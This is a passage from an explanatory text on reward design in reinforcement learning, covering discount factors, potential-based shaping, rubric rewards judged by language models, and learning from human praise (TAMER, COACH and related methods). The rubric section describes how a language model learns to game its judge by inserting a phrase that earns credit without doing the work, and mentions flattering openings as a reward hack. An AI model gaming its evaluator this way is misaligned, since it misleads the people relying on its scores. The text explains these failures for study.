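To check a published reward for this mistake, a reader needs the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a step. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave all four in full. For the other nine, they had to write to the authors.

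### How steeply to discount

Changing the discount factor can change the best policy even if the reward stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties for the delivery robot's 50 remaining steps total about 9.9 instead of 50, so the best policy is to finish the delivery. With a factor of 0.99, they total about 39.5, and the best policy is to crash.

Engineers often choose the discount factor to help the algorithm learn, not because they care less about later outcomes. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how much this choice affects which rewards work in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.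 A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents on 5,196 such rewards. One reward gave +0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents trained on it averaged between 87,000 and 102,000 steps not hungry over the whole of training. With a factor of 0.99, the range was 5,000 to 20,000. The researchers also ranked all the rewards by performance at each discount factor. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

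These scores cover the whole training run, so they reflect how fast the agents learned as well as their final behavior. Even so, a reward that works with one discount factor may not work with another. Changing the learning rate had a similar effect, as did most changes of algorithm. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C.

### Adding hints without changing the goal

OpenAI trained its agents for the team game Dota 2 with a reward that was a weighted sum of many signals from the game. When its researchers based the reward only on winning or losing, training was about ten times slower, according to Mathewson. Adding rewards to guide the agent is called reward shaping.

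The agent may pursue the hints instead of the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Each circle earned a net positive reward, as it did for the robot whose trainer rewarded every step towards her.

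Klassen (2016), in a lecture also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example of the problem. A bicycle rider loses 1 for each step and earns 100 at the goal, with no discounting. The designer then adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. If the rider goes back and forth for long enough, the total is more than the reward for reaching the goal.

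The remedy is to take back the 3 when the bicycle moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

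[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After n steps, all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term disappears if the final state has a potential of 0, or if the run continues forever with a discount factor below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. The extra rewards then add the same constant to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

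Suppose the robot in the corridor gets a reward of 1 at the door, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is minus the distance to the door. A robot one step away that goes straight in earns 1 plus a hint of 1, or 2 in total. If it first steps back and then forward again, it gets hints of −0.8 and 1.1 before earning the same 2 at the door, and after discounting its total is −0.8 + 0.99 + 1.62 = 1.81. The detour lowers the total by 0.19, the same amount as without the hints. But a robot three steps away now gets a hint of 1.2 for its first step forward, so it no longer has to reach the door by chance before it can learn anything.

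Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, only potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal.

The best potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor, that is 0.81 three steps from the door, 0.9 two steps away and 1 one step away. Each step forward then earns 0 in total and every other move earns less, so the robot can choose well by looking only one step ahead. Designers rarely know these values but can estimate them. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, each step earned −1 and moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, where the agent had to collect flags in order, the potential rose with each flag collected. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for an agent that stores a separate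 value for each state, shaping has the same effect as starting its value estimates at the potential, which leaves the task unchanged.

### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation leaves the potential of the final state, which can change which ending is best when episodes end in different states. Suppose one exit earns 1 and has a potential of 0, while another earns 0 but the designer has given it a potential of 5. With no discounting, the second exit is now better by 4. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the standard fix, which is to set the potential of every final state to 0. Grzes proposed it in 2017.

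Potential-based shaping can reward an agent for a mistake. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives an example in which an agent must fetch coffee in an office without breaking the decorations. Breaking one ends the episode, but the shaped reward gives the agent 0.9 or 1.0 for doing so, because the agent moves from a state with a negative potential to one with a potential of 0. The best policy is still to deliver the coffee, but an agent early in training may be drawn to breaking the decorations.

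Standing still can earn a hint as well. The corridor robot gets 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 for staying three steps from the door. If all its value estimates start at 0, it soon values standing still above anything it hasn't tried. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can help. If the designer adds 3 everywhere except at the door, standing still three steps away earns 0 and stepping forward from there earns 0.9. But the final step through the door now earns −1, because the door's potential has to stay at 0. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly the agent will find it.

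Many modern systems also change the hints during training, for example as their estimates of value improve. The classical guarantee assumes that the potential stays fixed, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent learns from stored experience, its saved rewards may contain old potentials, which do not cancel against the current ones.

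The gains on real robots may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potentials with ordinary hints on a humanoid robot and found that potentials sped up learning only slightly. But performance depended much less on the exact size of the terms, so the designer has less tuning to do. A simpler change is to penalize every step instead of rewarding the goal. Sowerby and Zhou (2022) found in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* that agents learned faster this way, though they tested it mainly with one algorithm in small environments. The delivery robot example also shows the risk of a step penalty when a crash ends the episode.

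### What designers do in practice

Published driving rewards mostly ignore this theory. Knox and colleagues judged that at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used shaping, with hints that included staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes and steering straight. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They studied eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. In one of the eight, on racing, the researchers reported that their car missed the best line through the track partly because it always tried to stay in the middle, which its reward encouraged.

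Most designers write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the reward. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had worked this way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the four reward numbers. Those who placed in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the obvious reward, 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the participants added hints.

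More than half of the final rewards (53%) did not express the task. The researchers computed the best policy for each reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the obvious reward, in every layout of the grid. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The usual mistake was to rate each situation separately and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The agent is then only hungry, so it earns 0.3 at every step, or up to 60 in an episode. If it leaves to find food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 at each step while it is both hungry and thirsty. Of the participants, 83% described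 rating situations like this, but only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also report a weaker finding, that 68% of participants overfitted their reward to their algorithm. This figure covers the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier attempt by the same person did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. But the researchers did not test the rewards with the participants' own algorithms and settings, so a reward counted as overfitted could still have been a good choice for the agent its designer trained.

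The participants were mostly students and had only an hour. But they had to choose only four numbers, for a world of at most 36 squares, which is easier than designing a reward for a real car.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for adjusting hints that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and for cases where watching the agent teaches the designer something about the goal. Sony's team, for example, learned from its cautious racer that progress was not the same as winning. Knox and colleagues object to changing the definition of success until a particular algorithm does well. They offer eight checks for a finished reward, including the comparison with a parked car and a search for missing or overlapping terms. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found no other general method for validating driving rewards. It notes that nobody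 can check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in every traffic situation, and proposes using programs that generate dangerous scenarios.

Another response is to stop taking the written reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. Suppose she tested a robot on grass and gravel, and her reward doesn't cover ice. The method considers many possible true goals and checks whether her reward would have produced good behaviour on grass and gravel under each one. Goals that make ice harmless and goals that make it disastrous both pass this check, so a cautious robot goes around the ice. Many participants in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote rewards that worked only in the easier layouts, which supports the assumption that a reward may be reliable only in the situations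 its designer considered. The drawbacks are that the robot will also avoid new things that are harmless, and that someone has to supply the list of possible goals.

### Rewards from language models

In 2023 Ma and colleagues published *Eureka*, a system that uses the language model GPT-4 to write reward code. The model receives a simulated environment's source code and a task description, and proposes several reward functions. The system trains an agent on each, scores the agents with a separate measure of success, and gives the model the best reward function, along with statistics on how each of its terms changed during training. The model then writes improved versions. Across 29 simulated tasks, the rewards from *Eureka* beat those written by human experts on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

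This is trial and error, done much faster. A person still has to supply the measure of success, and if that measure is wrong, the search will find rewards that produce the wrong behaviour. The search also favours rewards that suit the learning algorithm it uses, which is the overfitting that Booth and colleagues describe.

A language model can also provide the reward itself. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), the user describes the objective or gives a few examples of it in a prompt, and the model judges the agent's behaviour. The user doesn't have to collect the large sets of human judgements that other methods need. This approach suits goals that are easier to describe than to program, such as negotiating politely.

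By 2025, developers were using rubrics to train language models on questions with no single correct answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. For a question about chest pain, it might give 5 points for telling the person to seek urgent care, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for plain language, and take off 4 for recommending a dose without asking about allergies. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer that recommends urgent care in plain language but also recommends a dose without asking about allergies scores 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 out of 10, so the reward is 0.3. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall mark.

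Gunjal and colleagues (2025) tested both versions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the model trained with their best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that simply rated each answer on a scale. A language model also marks HealthBench using rubrics, so part of the gain may come from training on the same kind of marking used in the test.

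Rubrics bring back the problems of hand-written rewards. In the chest pain example, asking about medicines in plain language earns 5 points, as much as telling the person to seek urgent care. Anything the rubric leaves out has no effect on the score.

The judge adds errors of its own, and training makes them more common. Suppose a judge grades 95% of ordinary answers correctly, but gives any answer containing the phrase "considering your current medication" credit for asking about medicines. An agent that happens to use this phrase earns the points without asking anything, so it learns to use the phrase in every answer. The judge's accuracy on that criterion then falls far below 95%, although the judge has not changed.

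Moonshot AI's rubrics for its language model Kimi K2 include rules against opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and against explaining why the answer is good, according to the company's 2025 technical report. Moonshot AI added these rules to prevent reward hacking. The company also warns that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question has no clear answer.

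## Using a person's praise and criticism as the reward

When a goal is hard to put into code or a rubric, a person can judge the agent as it acts, which researchers call giving evaluative feedback. In the simplest scheme, one key sends +1 for praise, another sends −1 for criticism, and the agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of these numbers, as it would with a reward from a program. The trainer doesn't have to write any code, and she can judge a task that she couldn't do herself. But she usually gives her judgements one at a time, while the agent adds them up.

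### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

The robot in the corridor never finished because its trainer praised every step towards her and ignored every step away. Criticising the steps away looks like an easy fix. But if the trainer notices only half of them, a step forward earns 1 and a step back costs 0.5 on average. One step from the goal, the robot can step in, earn 1 and end the episode. If it steps back and forth for ever instead, it earns

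−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

where γ is the discount factor. At 0.75 the loop is worth 0.57, so the robot finishes. At 0.99 it is worth 24.6, so the robot circles. The switch comes at about 0.82. To make finishing the better choice at 0.99, the trainer would have to criticise more than 97% of the steps back.

People who train agents usually praise more than they criticise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone looked at 46 trainers, 27 of whom had taught Tetris and 19 Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. All but one of the 46 gave more praise than criticism, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines in a game. In the kitchen study by Thomaz and colleagues, 16 of the 18 participants praised more often than they criticised in the first quarter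 of training, when the robot was generally at its worst.

Earlier designers had mostly avoided the problem, without naming it, by discounting future rewards heavily. Engineers rarely choose a discount factor below 0.9 for a programmed reward, but Knox and Stone found that Cobot's designers had used 0.7 and the kitchen robot's designers had used 0.75. At 0.75, a reward ten steps away keeps about 6% of its value. One team used 0.99 to train the controller of a prosthetic arm, but their program took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

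### TAMER: acting on the next judgement only

A discount factor of 0 removes the problem, because the agent no longer adds up future rewards. The corridor robot compares +1 for stepping forward with −0.5 for stepping back, and steps forward. Knox and Stone (2009) built their TAMER framework on this idea in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she judges it, so the agent doesn't need to work them out.

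At each time step, a TAMER agent does the following:

1. It adds up the keypresses since the last step. If there are none, it leaves its model of the trainer unchanged, because she may have looked away or stopped training.
2. It shares the feedback among the recent actions that the trainer could have been reacting to.
3. It compares the feedback with what the model predicted for those actions, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. This is ordinary regression, the fitting of a model to numerical examples.
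4. It predicts the feedback for every action it could take now, and takes the one with the highest prediction.

The second step shares credit among several actions because people take time to react. In Mountain Car, the agent chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time the trainer pressed a key, it had already moved on to another action. Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. An action that began within the last 0.15 seconds therefore gets no credit. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

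Unlike most reinforcement learners, the agent also doesn't need to try random actions. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps criticising it until the prediction for some other action is higher. This works only if the trainer knows about the better action.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone compared them with four methods that learned from the game's own score. These cleared five lines or fewer by the third game, but the best of them reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents further. In Mountain Car, the human-trained agents were ahead for about five attempts before a standard algorithm tuned for longer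 training caught up.

The 2009 agents used linear models with inputs that the researchers had chosen by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used a neural network instead, so that the agent could learn from the screen images of the Atari game Bowling. To let it learn within a few minutes, they first trained part of the network, without human feedback, on images from random play until it could compress two screen images (51,200 numbers) into 100 numbers. While a person trained it, the agent stored every judgement and learned from it repeatedly.

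Nine people practised for 10 minutes and then each trained an agent for 15 minutes, typically giving roughly 1,000 judgements each. Six of the agents beat their trainers' own scores, and the other three matched them. At the time, several deep reinforcement learning methods that used the game's score reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270, even after days of training. However, each trainer's own score came from just two games, and Warnell and colleagues tested the method only on Bowling, which suits it because the player repeats the same short sequence in every frame.

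The bowling study also shows that the right allowance for delay depends on the task. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues found that spreading the credit evenly over about four seconds worked better than using a delay curve from the 2009 work, which puts most of the credit on the last second. A designer can find a suitable allowance by timing a few trainers on the real task.

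### VI-TAMER: looking further ahead

With a discount factor of 0, the trainer has to teach the right action for every situation, because the agent learns which actions to take but not the goal they serve. If something blocks the route she taught, the agent has no goal that would lead it to look for another.

Knox and Stone designed VI-TAMER to find out whether an agent could learn from a person's feedback and still plan ahead. It uses TAMER's model of the trainer as a reward function, and adds a standard planning method called value iteration. While the trainer watches, two processes run side by side. One updates the model R̂(s, a), which predicts the feedback for action a in state s. The other goes through all the states again and again, and sets the value of each one to the best total the agent could get from there:

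V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. The agent then takes the action that gives the largest total. The planner needs a map of the environment, because it must know where each action leads.

Knox and Stone tested this in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest path from start to goal took 19 moves. They recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them to teach a robot to find water as fast as possible. The robot moved about every 0.8 seconds, and between moves its planner went through the whole grid about 40 times, so the robot's behaviour was close to the best possible for what the trainer had taught it so far. If it failed to reach the water, the likely cause was the learning objective rather than a weak learning algorithm.

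Each trainer worked with one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1, until the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Performance fell as the discount factor rose. Significantly more robots reached the water all five times with a factor of 0 than with a factor of 1 (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. After training, Knox and Stone found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 trainers' reward models (83%). With a discount factor of 1, an agent that maximised its return under any of those 35 models would never reach the water.

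At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than any robot that did. Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working and changed their methods. With factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more criticism than praise, but half of the trainers who gave mostly criticism had still created a positive circuit.

An experiment with Mountain Car found the same pattern using fixed reward models from 19 earlier trainers. Agents performed as badly as possible with all 19 models when the discount factor was 1, and with 18 of them when it was 0.99. For every trainer, agents also collected more predicted praise per attempt with a factor of 1 than with a factor of 0. These trainers had no chance to adapt because they had originally worked with agents that considered only immediate feedback. The failures in the grid world are stronger evidence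 because the trainers there could adapt.

### Letting the reward continue after the goal

The corridor robot avoids the goal because reaching it ends the praise. The designer can change this by sending the robot back to the start when it reaches the goal and letting the reward continue. If the robot always steps forward, it now earns 1 at every step, which adds up to 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. Going back and forth is still worth 24.6, so reaching the goal is again the better choice.

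A trainer who is slightly too generous adds roughly the same amount to the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, this adds the same total to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But in a task that ends when the agent reaches the goal, it adds more to the return of policies that take longer to get there.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid world experiment with this one change and 107 trainers. Success was now about equally high for every discount factor below 1. Full success was most common at 0.99, but the differences between these factors were small enough to be due to chance. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time an agent had successfully learned from live human reward while giving substantial weight to the distant future.

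They then tested what the successful robots had learned. First, they started each robot from ten squares off the best path. Of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. Next, they blocked the best path close to the goal. Nine of these 19 robots found another way, compared with one of 14 at a factor of 0.9 and none at lower factors. So planning ahead helped some robots deal with a change their trainers had never seen. Robots with different discount factors may also have explored different parts of the grid during training, which could explain some of the difference between discount factors in the first test.

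### Why the loops come back in larger tasks

The planner could update every square many times between moves because the grid had only 30. Larger tasks have too many states for this, and most practical algorithms mainly update states close to where the agent is. Knox and Stone tested a version of VI-TAMER with this limitation. The median robot took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the full planner, even though the reward continued after the goal.

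They suspect that praise is again the cause. The robot starts with a value of 0 for every square. Because most feedback is positive, visited squares soon have higher values than unvisited ones, so the robot stays near them. A shaping reward can cause the same problem if it makes standing still look better than anything untried. The trainer can't easily correct this, because she can't praise the robot for steps near the goal if it never goes there. Higher starting values would make the robot explore more, but it would then spend much of its time ignoring its trainer, who might give up.

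A simple way to prevent positive circuits is never to praise the robot. If every step brings criticism, the robot does best by reaching the goal as soon as possible. But this works only if reaching the goal is the quickest way to end the episode. In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the water. A robot that receives only criticism should head for the pit, just as the delivery robot crashed to escape its step penalties.

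With the pit in place, the full planner again did best when the reward continued after each ending. But when the water and the pit ended the episode, more robots reached the water ten times with the limited planner than with the full one (p = 0.04, with 30 trainers). Knox and Stone think this happened because the limited planner was worse at finding positive circuits.

In 2014, Knox and Stone recommended that practical systems learn only from immediate feedback, and that researchers study far-sighted learning in continuing tasks, which have no set end.

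### The same action can earn praise or criticism

TAMER and VI-TAMER both use a model that predicts feedback from the state and the action alone. The model can adapt to a trainer whose standards change slowly, because it gives more weight to recent feedback. But it cannot represent a trainer who judges an action by comparing it with what the agent usually does.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people make this comparison. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. Some participants had a bad dog, which walked straight through the green squares. Others had a middling dog, which avoided them but took a detour, or a good dog, which took the shortest permitted route. After each step, participants gave feedback on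 a slider from −50 to 50, whose labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats.

The researchers programmed the dogs in advance. Each dog behaved in its usual way for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the middling route. Participants therefore judged the same first step, and only the dog's past behaviour differed.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
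|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Middling | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. Responses varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 20 points in each group, but the difference between the bad dog and each of the other two was clearly larger than chance would explain.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback is closer to an advantage than to a reward. Suppose the bad route is worth 2 to the trainer, the middling route 6 and the good route 10. The middling route then has an advantage of about +4 for a dog that almost always takes the bad route, and about −4 for a dog that almost always takes the good one.

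The results don't fit this formula exactly. For a dog that always takes the middling route, taking it again has an advantage of 0, but participants gave that dog the most negative feedback. They may have been criticising it for failing to improve. The difference in feedback between the middling and good dogs could be due to chance, so the study is much better evidence that people take past behaviour into account than that they compute an advantage.

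In the title of an earlier paper, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) ask whether rewards and punishments are "reinforcement or communication". MacGlashan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that using people's feedback as a reward often creates positive circuits, and that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on. Both findings make sense if people use praise to communicate. A trainer who praises each step towards the goal is telling the agent that the step was right, and doesn't mean for it to go back and repeat the step for more praise. Once the agent knows what to do, she has little reason to keep telling it, although she may also give less feedback because she is tired.

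If an agent treats silence as a reward of 0, it will misinterpret a trainer who stops commenting because she is satisfied. An action that used to earn 1 now earns 0, so the agent's estimate of its value falls and it may switch to a worse action. The 2009 version of TAMER avoids this by not learning from silence.

### COACH: feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH for trainers who judge an agent against its usual behaviour. It has no model of the trainer and no estimate of future reward. When the trainer gives feedback f on action a in state s, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

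Δθ = α f ∇log π(a | s; θ)

where α is the learning rate. This is the REINFORCE update with the trainer's feedback in place of (r − b), the reward minus a baseline. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely and silence changes nothing.

If the feedback equals the true advantage on average, the updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve. If the trainer is too generous by the same amount towards every action in a given state, the average update stays the same, just as a baseline doesn't change REINFORCE's average update. But her judgements have to account for long-term consequences, and she has to know how the agent usually behaves, which in practice she can only guess from watching it.

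An advantage also changes as the agent improves, much as a skilled animal trainer's feedback does. Praise for a good action shrinks as the agent adopts it, a large improvement earns more praise than a small one, and a half-right action can earn praise early in training and criticism later.

On a robot, COACH has to deal with delay as well. The version for real-time use works in three steps:

1. The robot takes an action. The algorithm looks back d steps, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and works out which changes to the policy would have made the action it took then more likely.
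2. It adds these changes to a running record, after first multiplying the old record by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that older actions gradually fade.
3. When feedback arrives, it changes the policy in proportion to the feedback and the record.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The trainer could send +1, −1 or +4. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999 and the share took almost four minutes to halve, which let the trainer reward everything the robot had done in a session.

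The robot learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions, such as following a pink ball. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when close, then taught it to do the same with a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then pressed +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without being lured.

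TAMER learned the three simple behaviours on the same robot but failed on the other two, partly because it forgot earlier training. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simple test. They praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they praised it once for this, it moved forward.

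This is because TAMER treats the size of the feedback as the correct rating of the action. Suppose that, after the many quick keypresses for staying still, its model predicts 5 for that action and 3 for moving forward. A single +1 for staying still is then evidence that 5 was too high. If the model moves its prediction 60% of the way from 5 to 1, the new prediction is 2.6, which is lower than the 3 for moving forward. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes the agent more likely to do it again.

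These trials show what a skilled trainer can do with COACH, but not how well it works for anyone else. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm used feedback.

COACH can also bring positive circuits back if the record lasts too long. An action receives credit for later feedback, multiplied by λ for each step of delay, so λ works like a discount factor. With a λ of 0.99, the corridor robot's step back would get its own −0.5, plus most of the praise for the next step forward and a gradually shrinking share of the feedback after that. A long record is therefore safer when a person occasionally gives feedback on a whole sequence than when they praise every step.

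### Getting more from each judgement

Praise and criticism carry little information. If a robot turns too far to the right and its trainer presses −1, the robot still has to find out whether it should have turned less, turned left or stopped. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) lets the trainer give corrective feedback instead, such as "more to the left". This is easier to give than a demonstration, because the trainer doesn't need to know exactly how far the robot should turn.

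CueLearner trains a neural network to predict the correction for any action in any state. When the agent proposes an action, CueLearner shifts it slightly in the predicted direction, then repeats this with the new action until the shifts become very small or reach a set limit. During training, the agent uses these corrected actions in every second episode until a certain number of episodes have passed.

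The reward still comes from a program. In a simulated billiards game, for example, the agent earned 1 for each shot that pocketed a ball. The trainer's corrections affect which actions the agent tries, but not how those actions are rewarded. A poor correction can therefore waste time, but it can't give the agent a new goal or create a positive circuit, a loop of actions the agent can repeat to keep gaining reward.

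With 500 to 1,000 corrections, the billiards agent needed about a third fewer training steps. Schiavi and colleagues needed five times as many labels to get the same gain from good-or-bad feedback. In a second task, where a four-legged robot had to find its way to a goal, good-or-bad feedback needed almost ten times as many labels as corrections. Demonstrations did better still in that task, with only 50 to 100 labels. In these comparisons, the feedback came from programs, which made none of the mistakes a person would. The researchers used human feedback only in a final navigation test, and then ran the resulting policy on a physical robot.

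Other researchers are trying to collect feedback without asking the trainer to do anything. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, review systems that read feedback from brain activity. When a person sees a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a dip in voltage within about 0.3 seconds, followed by a rise. Using this signal could reduce the trainer's effort and reaction time. But a program has to distinguish the signal from other brain activity, and it will sometimes be wrong. The signal also gives little indication of how bad the mistake was, so Poole and Lee suggest that it may be easier to sort such feedback into categories, such as good and bad, than to assign it a magnitude.

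### Which reading suits which trainer

The same keypress can be read as a reward to add up, a rating of one action or a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour. To find out which reading fits best, a designer can run a small version of the dog study, showing several trainers the same action from an agent that has been doing badly and from one that has been doing well, and checking whether their feedback changes.

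| How the agent uses +1 | When it suits | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| As a reward to add up (VI-TAMER) | The task continues after the goal, and the designer has a map small enough for full planning | The total feedback around short loops, and whether silence counts as 0 |
| As a rating of the action (TAMER) | The trainer watches closely, and her feedback on an action stays about the same over time | Whether weak praise late in training lowers a rating |
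| As an improvement on usual behaviour (COACH) | The trainer follows the agent's progress and stops commenting when she is satisfied | How long the record of past actions lasts, and whether she can see what the agent usually does |
| As a correction to the action (CueLearner) | A program can score success, but the agent rarely succeeds by chance | Whether trainers agree on the direction |

Trainers who find it hard to rate a single action may find it easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer. These methods all rely on an attentive trainer, so they are poorly suited to feedback from large numbers of occasional users, such as thumbs-up ratings of a chatbot's replies.

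### What people who cannot program can teach

There is good evidence that ordinary people can train agents this way on small tasks. In the 2009 experiments, at least a quarter of the trainers in each task didn't know how to program. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as or slightly better than the 15 who had one, although four people are too few for a firm conclusion. In the grid world where reward continued after the goal, Mechanical Turk workers succeeded after only video instructions, a chance to control the robot themselves and a practice session. The researchers never told them what number each key sent.

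These trainers could also teach tasks they couldn't do well themselves, as the bowling scores show. Knox and Stone give the examples of flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, and steering a robot with too many motors for a simple set of controls. A person who couldn't demonstrate either task can often still tell whether it is going well.

But engineers had made many of the important decisions before any of these trainers pressed a key. They chose the actions, the information the agent could use, the allowance for delay, the discount factor and what happened at the goal. A trainer can't see these settings, and the grid world experiments show that two of them, the discount factor and what happens at the goal, can determine whether her praise leads the agent to the goal or away from it. A product for the public would need defaults that work with generous, inconsistent trainers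 who lose interest.

If a program can already score the task, a person's feedback is most useful at the start of training. The Tetris trainers got their agents to about 66 lines within three games. Methods that used the game's score had barely begun to learn by then, though two of them later did thousands of times better. Knox and Stone therefore proposed relying more on human feedback early in training and more on the programmed reward for fine-tuning. When the goal depends on the trainer's own taste, such as how close a robot should follow her, no such score exists, and the agent has to learn from her feedback alone.

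## Training a model to predict people's judgements

A person training an agent with TAMER could watch everything it did because it learned within minutes. Deep reinforcement learning on an Atari game can take a thousand hours of play, which a person would need about six months to watch at 40 hours a week. Reading every answer a language model produces in training would take even longer. If a training run produces a million answers and each takes a minute to read, one person would need about eight years of full-time work.

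Engineers therefore ask people to judge a small sample of behaviour and use a reward model, like TAMER's model of its trainer, to score the rest. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asking people about less than 1% of the agents' experience.

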